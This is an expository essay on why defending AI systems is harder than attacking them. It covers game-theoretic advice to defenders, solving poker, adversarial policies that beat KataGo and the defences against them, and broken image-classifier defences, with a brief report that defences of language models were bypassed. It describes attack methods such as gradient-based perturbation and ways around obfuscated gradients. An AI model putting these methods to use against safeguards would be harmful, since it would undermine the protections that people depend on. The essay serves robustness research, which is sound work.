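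The theorem assumes that the players meet once, that both know the payoffs, and that the attacker can compute anything the defender can and can also solve linear equations. It excludes games with certain coincidental ties, which tiny random changes to the payoffs would remove. The result is interesting only if the attacker couldn't have succeeded without the advice. Whether that is true depends on an unproved conjecture, and even then the gap in difficulty is narrow, since both problems can be solved in polynomial time.

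A second example has a wider gap. A defender divides guards of strengths 5, 4, 3 and 2 between two gates, and an attacker of strength 7 chooses one gate. The stronger side wins. A tie goes to a coin toss at the left gate and to the defender at the right gate. The attacker should choose the left gate two times in three if the guards can split evenly, as they can here (5 + 2 and 4 + 3), and half the time if they can't. With hundreds of guards, deciding whether an even split exists is NP-complete. But the defender's best strategy uses an even split whenever there is one, so if the defender publishes that strategy, the attacker can see whether one exists.

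The theorem is about what attackers can compute, not how much defenders lose. A defender who follows the advice still holds the expected loss to the value of the game, even if the attacker knows all of the advice. The defender does give up the chance that the attacker would have made a mistake. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off is hard to measure in their model.

Advice about facts can sometimes help only one side. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. The defender is sure to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two, provided that player knows which situation they are in. If an AI adviser tells both players everything, each wins half the time, no better than with no advice. If it gives advice only in the defender's two situations, the defender wins those and half of the others, or 75 per cent overall.

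But silence can give information away too. In another of their examples, which is not zero-sum, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack, leaving the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI whose goal is to help will announce it when the defender is strong, which deters any attack and raises the payoff to 3. The attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which lowers the defender's payoff to −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, although the AI never said anything false.

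The most direct way around the theorem is to advise defenders privately. Mattsson and colleagues note that developers already do this to some extent when they release their most capable models to vetted users first. An AI could also ask follow-up questions that are easier for a real defender to answer than for an attacker. But attackers can invent answers, or behave well for several conversations to get better advice later. They will do so whenever the advice is worth more to them than the effort of pretending.

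## Designing by repeated attack: poker and Go programs

In the two-door example, anyone can work out the owner's best mixed strategy on paper. That is impractical in larger games, but a designer with a program that finds the best attack on any given strategy can use it to build a better strategy. The designer attacks the current strategy, adjusts it in response, repeats this many times, and averages all the resulting strategies.

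Repairing only the latest exploit can be worse than repairing nothing. If the owner moves the guard each night to the door the thief tried the night before, a thief who notices will alternate doors, taking goods worth 1 one night and 3 the next, or 2 on average. The owner would have lost only 1 a night by leaving the guard at the door to the goods worth 3.

### Regret matching

A better rule takes account of every past attack. The regret for a post is the amount the owner would have saved so far by keeping the guard there every night. Under regret matching, a rule from 1956 that Tammelin, Burch and colleagues describe in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, the owner ignores posts with negative regret and chooses among the others with probabilities proportional to their regrets. The thief knows each night's probabilities and tries the door with the higher expected gain. If the owner starts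 with a coin toss, the first three nights go like this:

| Night | Chance the guard is at the first door | Door the thief tries | Expected loss | Regret for first door so far | Regret for second door so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | First | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | Second | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | Second | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

On the fourth night the regrets are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the guard stands at the first door with probability 3/4. This happens to be the best possible strategy, but the owner doesn't stay with it. If the thief tries the first door that night, the regrets become 2.25 and −1.75, and the guard spends the whole fifth night at the first door. The nightly probabilities keep changing, and only their average is sure to approach an unexploitable strategy.

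The average works because regret can't grow quickly. Tammelin and colleagues give the standard bound of L√(*kT*) on the total regret after *T* rounds with *k* possible actions, where L is the largest difference the choice of action can make in one round. For the guard, L is 3 and *k* is 2, so the total regret after 10,000 nights is at most about 424, or 0.042 a night. Call this average regret ε, and let *v* be the value of the game, which is 3/4 here.

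1. The thief picks the better door every night, so the owner's average loss is at least what the thief would have taken by trying the same door throughout. The average strategy would lose exactly that amount to a thief at that door. It therefore loses no more, whichever door the thief tries, than the owner lost on average.
2. By the definition of regret, the owner's average loss is at most ε more than the best single post would have lost over the same nights.
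3. The share of nights on which the thief tried each door is itself a mixed strategy. By the minimax theorem, some post holds the loss against any mixed strategy to *v* or less.

The average strategy therefore loses at most *v* + ε to any thief, or about 0.79 after 10,000 nights. Halving ε takes four times as many nights. The owner doesn't need to know the value of the game or predict the attacks in advance.

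The owner can also replace the attack-finder with a second copy of the same rule, which chooses for the thief. Tammelin and colleagues note that if both sides' average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from its average strategy.

### Games with too many strategies to list

Regret matching stores a number for every possible action, which is impractical when there are billions of actions. *Dueling algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2018) shows how a designer can sometimes avoid storing them all.

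In one example, two search engines compete for a user who wants one of *n* pages, and the engine that ranks that page higher wins. An engine with no rival would list the pages by popularity. But a rival can copy that list and move the top page to the bottom, which puts every other page one place higher. If the pages are about equally popular, the rival wins two times in three with three pages, and almost always when *n* is large.

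A company that wants an unexploitable ranking has to randomize. Ten pages have 3,628,800 possible orders, but the company's chance of winning depends only on how likely each page is to appear in each place, which takes just 100 numbers to describe. The expected result is bilinear, meaning it is a sum of terms that each multiply one of the company's numbers by one of its rival's. Finding the best reply to a given mixture of rankings therefore means assigning 10 pages to 10 places, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

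Immorlica and colleagues prove that in bilinear games, a designer who can find approximate best responses for both sides can use polynomially many of them to find approximately unexploitable strategies. In these games, any fast method of attack therefore gives a fast method of design. Their algorithm is a low-regret method, like regret matching. The error in its guarantee shrinks only with the cube root of the error in the best responses, so making the best responses 1,000 times more accurate makes the guarantee only 10 times tighter.

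Immorlica and colleagues don't need this reduction for the ranking contest, because a short list of constraints describes all possible mixtures of rankings, and linear programming can use that list to find an unexploitable mixture. They use the reduction for a contest between data-compression programs, where they don't know of such a list.

Design can be much harder than attack when a game has no special structure. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) studies zero-sum games in which each side has *N* strategies and can look up its best response to any mixed strategy in a single step. It gives an algorithm that approximately solves any such game in time on the order of √*N*, compared with *N* for the best methods without this lookup, and proves that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

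Suppose a strategy consists of 80 yes-or-no choices, so *N* is 2⁸⁰. An attacker who knows the strategy needs one step. Ignoring constant factors, the designer needs about 2⁴⁰ steps, or nearly 13 days at a million steps a second. With 120 choices, the attacker still needs one step, but the designer needs more than 36,000 years at the same speed.

This is stronger support for the pessimists than the argument from logical form, because it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture about complexity classes. But it applies to a designer who can learn about the game only by looking up payoffs and best responses. Most designers can read the rules and look for structure. Hazan and Koren point out that when payoffs have a suitable form, such as a linear one, the time often grows only as a power of log *N*, and log₂ *N* is 120 for the 120-choice game.

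### Solving limit poker

Poker has this kind of structure. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each get two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. The players bet in four rounds, with fixed bet sizes. A strategy must specify what to do at every decision point, meaning every combination of cards and bets that a player might see. Even a toy version of poker with six cards and 288 decision points has more than 10⁸⁶ strategies that involve no randomness (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*), and the square root of that number is still more than 10⁴³.

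Counterfactual regret minimization runs a separate copy of regret matching at each decision point instead of listing every strategy. The work in each round therefore grows with the number of decision points, which is vastly smaller than the number of strategies. Each copy records how much more each action would have won, weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that point. The regret for the whole strategy is never more than the sum of the regrets at the separate points, so reducing them makes the whole strategy harder to exploit.

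Limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging those that differ only in the names of the suits. Bowling and colleagues solved it with CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regrets to zero. In the original method, an action that has done badly for a long time isn't tried again until its total regret rises above zero, whereas CFR+ tries it again as soon as it becomes useful. The two methods have the same theoretical guarantee, but CFR+ is much faster in practice. On random games with 1,000 strategies per player, Tammelin and colleagues needed 331 rounds of CFR+ to reach a level of accuracy that the older method hadn't reached after 10,000.

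The resulting program, Cepheus, took 1,579 rounds over 68.5 days on 4,800 processors, or about 900 core-years of work. Compression reduced the space needed to store the numbers from 262 terabytes to 10.9.

Poker researchers measure a strategy by its exploitability, which is how far its result against a best response falls below the value of the game. A guard who tosses a coin has an exploitability of 0.75, the difference between a loss of 1.5 and the game's value. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind, the compulsory bet that sets the stakes, per hand. With a $10 big blind, an opponent playing the best response would win about one cent a hand.

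Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because luck would hide the small edge that a perfect opponent would have over Cepheus. Someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, for 70 years would still have about a one in 20 chance of finishing behind. Cepheus is therefore a nearly unexploitable strategy for a game that people play for money.

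The theoretical guarantee applies to the average strategy, but Bowling and colleagues found that Cepheus's current strategy was less exploitable and used it instead. This was safe because they could measure the exploitability of both.

### The price of a best response

This measurement had become practical only a few years earlier. The usual way to find an exact best response visits every state of the game, and limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ of them. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) estimated that this would take ten years at three billion states a second. They avoided most of the work by processing together all the hands a player might hold, since the opponent can't tell them apart and so acts the same way against each. With this and other shortcuts, the calculation took 76 processor-days, or about one day on 72 processors.

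Designing Cepheus therefore took roughly 4,300 times as much computation as attacking it, though the comparison is rough because the processors differed. The ratio is so large because the design took 1,579 rounds, each requiring about as much computation as two or three best responses. Even in the best example of a successful design, attack takes much less labour or money than design. But an attacker who computes a best response gains at most a thousandth of a big blind per hand, and the designer has to do the larger computation only once.

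Exact best responses also showed how misleading the results of ordinary competition had been. Bowling and colleagues compared how much earlier programs would lose to a best response with how much those programs lost in matches against Cepheus.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2008) | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 106 | 8 |
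| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 1 | – |

*Losses are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.*

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was nearly twice as exploitable. A strong opponent that doesn't target a particular program's weaknesses may never expose them.

The earlier programs were exploitable largely because their designers had solved a simplified game. They grouped similar hands together and applied regret minimization to the groups. Johanson and colleagues tracked two such strategies during training and found that their exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first, then slowly rose, even as the strategies kept improving in the simplified game.

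### No-limit poker

Simplifying the game does more damage in no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any number of their chips. The version used in the main annual competition for poker programs has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to store. The leading programs of 2016 grouped hands and considered only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, they treated it as one of those sizes.

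Nobody could compute an exact best response in a game of this size, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a cheap substitute called local best response. It works in four steps:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the opponent might hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the opponent acts, it asks the opponent's program how likely that action would have been with each possible pair, and updates the probabilities.
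3. For each bet it considers, it works out how often the opponent would fold and how often its own hand would win if the opponent called and nobody bet again.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected gain.

This method looks only one move ahead, but it plays legal poker, so a best response must win at least as much on average. Lisý and Bowling tried it on the second- and third-placed programs from the 2016 competition and on two earlier programs from the University of Alberta. All four lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. Yet in matches among the top three programs of 2016, the winning margin was always less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

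The search won most of this money with bet sizes that the programs had probably allowed for, so grouping hands must have caused much of the loss. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. This program defended well only against the actions it considered. The search lost 536 per hand when limited to the same four actions, but won 2,403 per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

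These results also show that a failed attack proves little. The search lost 536 per hand where an exact best response using the same four actions would have won 90. A small change in when the search could bet also made a large difference to its winnings. Against the 2013 version of Hyperborean, it won 619 per hand when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 5,062 when it had to wait until the third round to bet. Researchers who had tried only the first setting might have concluded that Hyperborean was less exploitable than a player who always folds.

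Programs based on counterfactual regret minimization later beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em. Those wins show that the programs were stronger than the professionals, but the older programs' results show that a winning program can still be highly exploitable.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually a 19×19 grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Both players can see the whole board, but the game has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can store a move for each. KataGo, a leading open-source program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself.

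This self-play resembles the loop of attack and adjustment, because each version faces an opponent trying to beat it. In idealized forms of self-play, the strategies provably approach an unexploitable one. KataGo also plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose it as a target in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

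Researchers trained an attacking program against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It took only 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

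An attacker trained against the repaired program found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attack also worked without the passing rule. The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer.

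Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but a Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

### Three defences for Go programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a system trains on attacks found against it. The change stopped the original attacker almost completely. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), each time training new attackers against the defended program.

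They designed the second defence themselves, and it is closer to the loop described above. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. Only 18 per cent of KataGo's training games in each round were against the attacker, so that it would still be able to play normally. For the third defence, they trained a new program with a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, which might make it misjudge large rings. The new program used a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

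New attackers beat all three defences. In the table below, "search" is the number of positions the defended program examined per move, and "cost" is the attacker's training computation as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence | Attacker | Search | Cost | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
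| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

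Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original attack used 10 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training, based on a higher figure for that training. In their main result against the first defence, retraining raised the ring attack's success rate from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. The table's figures of 75 and 56 per cent better show how the defence holds up when KataGo has time to search.

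In the new "gift" attack, the attacker steered KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. KataGo played as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its network had information about which moves the rule forbids.

The fresh attacker is the fairest test of the nine-round defence, because it had learned only from an early attack on the original KataGo and had not trained against the versions in between. It still found a form of the ring attack, but the attack worked well only when KataGo searched few positions per move. The attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, which is already enough for superhuman play, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another newly trained attacker also failed against deeper search. The ninth-round attacker,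 which had been through every earlier round, still won 42 per cent at 65,536 positions, but it took about five times as much computation to train.

The percentages for computation also understate how much these attacks took relative to the defence, because they count all of KataGo's original training, most of which served to make it good at Go. The nine rounds added about 6,600 processor-days to the original 21,700. The fresh attacker took 1,401, or 21 per cent of what the defence added. The ninth-round attacker took 7,337, counting the earlier attackers it was built on, which is slightly more than the defence added. The transformer took little computation to train, and the attack on it used over four times as much in total, though most of that had gone into the original ring attack.

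Defending the program against attacks also made it worse at ordinary play. After nine rounds, it lost 66 per cent of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from. A designer who cares about both ordinary play and resistance to attack would have to weigh one against the other.

Changing the network may still help. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a program that alternates transformer layers with the usual layers. It played better overall and greatly reduced the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack, which had averaged 70 per cent. Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable to some ring positions. The attack used in the test had also been developed against a different program. KataGo passed similar tests after each round of repairs, then lost to attackers trained specifically to beat it.

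### Covering a game and learning from examples

Cepheus and the nine-round version of KataGo were built by similar procedures, and much of the difference in results comes from how much of the game each one covered. In every round, Cepheus updated separate numbers for each of its 13.8 trillion decision points, so an opponent couldn't lead it into a situation its training hadn't covered. Its designers then computed an exact best response to it, which takes every possible opposing strategy into account.

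KataGo can't store separate numbers for 10¹⁷² positions, so it learns from a sample of games and relies on its network to respond sensibly to everything else. This works extremely well for positions that arise when both players are trying to play well, but it worked much less well for rings. After each round, KataGo could beat the latest attacker more than 95 per cent of the time with a modest amount of search, and it could also beat all the earlier ones. But changing the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it, made the attack work again. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice these differences.

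The proof that the defender's average strategy becomes safe assumes that the attacker finds the best attack in every round. If the attacker sometimes misses it, the defender's losses may look low while the strategy is still exploitable. This happened in Go, where the attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. Those results suggested that the versions were robust, but the ninth-round attacker then beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

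No-limit poker programs fall between the two. Their designers covered every decision point in a simplified game, but their opponents could play the full game.

More encouragingly for defenders, training the attackers over the nine rounds of Go took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Stopping an attack takes little computation once someone has found it, so a defender could train against many more if varied attacks took less computation to find. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Wang and colleagues similarly thought it plausible that, with much more training, exploiting KataGo could take an impractical amount of computation, because each retrained attack needed more computation to succeed as often. Nine rounds are too few to tell whether attackers are running out of new rings.

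Researchers could also change how the program trains. KataGo mostly plays an opponent with its own habits and blind spots, so it may rarely see a position that exposes them. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the methods behind DeepNash. That program learned to approximate unexploitable play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a larger game tree than Go's. Without an exact best response, though, researchers could still judge such a program only by the attacks they had tried.

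An amateur can defeat most of these ring attacks, without needing a large collection of examples, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. Like the trading post's price list, this one simple condition deals with many attacks at once. KataGo trained on many positions where the condition mattered and still didn't learn to apply it reliably.

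## Why defences of image classifiers keep failing

KataGo learned to resist the ring attacks it had trained against, but not new variants of them. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, which researchers have measured for years with a standard test.

The test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which give the red, green and blue brightness of 1,024 points. The attacker knows everything about the model and may change each number by up to 8, a limit that researchers write as ε = 8/255. A model's clean accuracy is the share of 10,000 test photographs that it labels correctly without an attack, and its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack.

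Such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a model rescales an image's 3,072 numbers to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by 0.017.

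The changes that make a neural network misclassify a picture differ from picture to picture. Attackers find them by calculating the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect the model's error. The usual attack shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, while keeping the total change within a set limit.

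### A search inside a search

Adversarial training turns this attack into a defence. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, δ for a permitted change and L for the model's error. The designer looks for

min(θ) average(*x*, *y*) max(δ) L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*).

The inner search, over δ, looks for the most harmful change to each picture. The outer search looks for parameters that keep the error low despite those changes. The outer search takes more computation because the most harmful changes depend on the parameters, so the inner search has to start again after every parameter update.

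In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the computation used in training in forward passes. One forward pass runs the network once on one picture. An ordinary training step takes about three per picture. An adversarial step takes about 27, nine times as many, including 20 for ten rounds of attack.

Their best model trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats, which comes to about 13.5 billion forward passes. Attacking all 10,000 test pictures for 1,000 rounds each would take about 20 million passes, or 1/675 as many. Marro and Lombardi's theorem concerns specially constructed networks, but in this practical case the designer's task also takes far more computation than the attacker's.

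### Defences published and then broken

Researchers have proposed many other defences, and most of the prominent early ones failed. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences could make a strong one. Attacks designed against the combinations defeated them with only small changes to the pictures.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenders claimed, without proof, that each could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the defences relied mainly on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the threat models the defenders had chosen.

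A defence might round each pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the picture. But the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then try the resulting picture on the full defence. If a defence alters pictures at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

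The other two defences used adversarial training. One, by Madry and others, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the new attacks, which did not contradict its claims.

Defenders then began testing their work more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenders using adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, and most of the defences added no robustness.

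The attacks that broke these defences used no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an adaptive attack designed for a different defence. Some had trained their models against weak attacks, which left the models open to stronger ones, as in Go.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in defences of language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They got past all 12 defences they tested, and against most of them their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The original papers on most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

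### The record on CIFAR-10

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if an attack tailored to that model fools it more often. The table shows the leaderboard's most robust model from each of the selected years.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
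| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2018 model is by Madry and others, and the 2024 model is by Bartoldson and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 model first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) gives a higher figure, 75.28 per cent, for a modified version called MeanSparse, but a tailored attack has since reduced that to 73.10 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is only 42.66 per cent.

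In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that their network reached 76.63 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The network consists of artificial neurons that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. They used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, so they don't treat the result as directly comparable with the leaderboard. They also tried attacks that don't use gradients and attacks built against another network.

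There is still reason for caution because randomness and repeated processing both made gradients misleading in earlier defences. An earlier model that also relied on stable dynamics scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but 64.20 per cent when researchers added attacks built against the model it was based on. Until outsiders have designed attacks for the oscillator network, 73.71 per cent is the safer figure to cite as the record.

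Weak testing explains why so many defences failed after publication, but even the best-tested model still gets more than a quarter of the test pictures wrong under attack. To explain these errors, researchers have proposed that robust learning needs more data, that it needs too much computation, or that the test includes pictures nobody could label correctly.

### The need for more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple problem in which a learner sorts cases into two classes using *d* measurements. Each measurement contains a weak clue to the class and much larger random noise. Many weak clues together are reliable, so the learner can get 99 per cent of new cases right after seeing one labelled example.

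However, most of what the learner copies from one example is noise, and an attacker can exploit every measurement the learner weights wrongly. Averaging *n* examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √*n*. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, any learning method needs on the order of √*d* examples to be robust, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 3,072 measurements, √*d* is about 55.

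Photographs are more complicated, but experiments also support this explanation. When Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy was 47 per cent on new pictures, about 50 points lower than on the training pictures. More data helps. RobustBench lists two models from the same 2020 paper that use the same type of network. One has a robust accuracy of 57.14 per cent, and the other, which was trained with extra data, has 65.87 per cent.

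More data and larger networks may not be enough, though. Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 models and predicted from the results that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. The prediction extends far beyond their largest training run, which used a little over 10²¹ calculations, and assumes that nobody finds a better method.

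### Limits on computation

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argue that the main obstacle may be computation. They show that if one of *N* candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can find a nearly equally robust one with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of *N*. With 2*ᵈ* candidates, this number grows only in proportion to *d*. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result, since robust learning can need many more examples without needing an impossible number.

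However, the learner may have to check all the candidates. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task on which a simple rule does well when there is no attacker. A robust classifier also exists, and a learner could identify it from a reasonable number of examples. But they prove that any method that learns only from approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many steps to find it. Most common learning methods work this way, including the gradient methods that train neural networks.

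A second paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), relies on a standard cryptographic assumption instead of restricting the learning method. It constructs a task for which some classifier tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves, but such a classifier is computationally hard to learn.

These results show that designers can be unable to find a good defence even when one exists. Unlike Marro and Lombardi's theorem, they concern learning from typical data, which is closer to what designers do. But Bubeck and colleagues built their tasks to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising cats and ships is hard in the same way. Robust accuracy has risen steadily since 2018, but that doesn't settle the question, because the gains took enormous increases in computation.

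### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

The test assumes that changing each number by at most 8 never changes the right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled them.

On average, the people also mislabelled about 36 per cent of these pictures. If they had labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted limit for models. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 pictures as invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original object. In 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, the attack had made the object look like one from another class, such as a different animal, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

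Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46 per cent. Invalid pictures therefore account for a little over a quarter of the model's errors, and the other 1,902 are real mistakes.

The comparison with people is rough. Three colleagues are a small sample, and they got about one in ten of the unaltered pictures wrong, so some were hard to recognise even before the attack. On the other hand, the attacks targeted the model, not the people, and an attacker who could calculate what would confuse a particular person might cause more errors.

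### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change to a given picture will alter the model's answer. Athalye and colleagues left two such defences out of their study.

One way to certify a network is to calculate the range of values that each number inside it could take. Suppose an attacker can set an input *x* anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network computes ReLU(*x* − 0.3) and ReLU(0.7 − *x*). Each result lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the calculation puts their sum between 0.2 and 0.6. If the label changes only when the sum exceeds 0.5, this calculation can't certify the network. But the network is safe, because whenever one result rises the other falls by the same amount, so the sum is always 0.4.

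Checking every combination exactly would avoid this problem but can take far too long in a large network. Designers instead train networks for which the simple calculation works, and this restricts what the networks can learn. One such model from 2020, listed on RobustBench, is proven robust on 32.24 per cent of the test pictures. It classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 94.78 per cent for an ordinary model on the same list.

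AutoAttack left that model with a robust accuracy of 32.64 per cent, hardly more than the proof guarantees. The proof therefore underestimates the model's robustness only slightly, and nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from using a network that is easy to certify. A model that always answers "cat" would be perfectly stable and right 10 per cent of the time. The certified model does better than that, but few users would accept its error rate. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* also notes that certification methods that work for small models often don't scale well to larger ones.

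Adversarial training reduces accuracy less but doesn't prove that the model is robust. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary model, which is 99.5 per cent accurate on unaltered images. The robust models were on average 12.01 points less accurate, and the ten most robust were 5.85 points less accurate. Part of the gap comes from the use of older types of network. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary versions of the same type, the average difference was 7.92 points.

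### What gets published

The published record may make defence look harder than it is, partly because an attack paper needs only one success, while a defence paper implicitly claims that its defence works against every attack. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (May 2026) describes this difference in standards, and adds that a surprising weakness is easier to publish than a small improvement in security and that companies often keep their defences secret.

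The paper counts 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security. The four main security conferences published two to three and a half times as many of these attack papers as defence papers, but defence papers outnumbered attack papers at the AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI.

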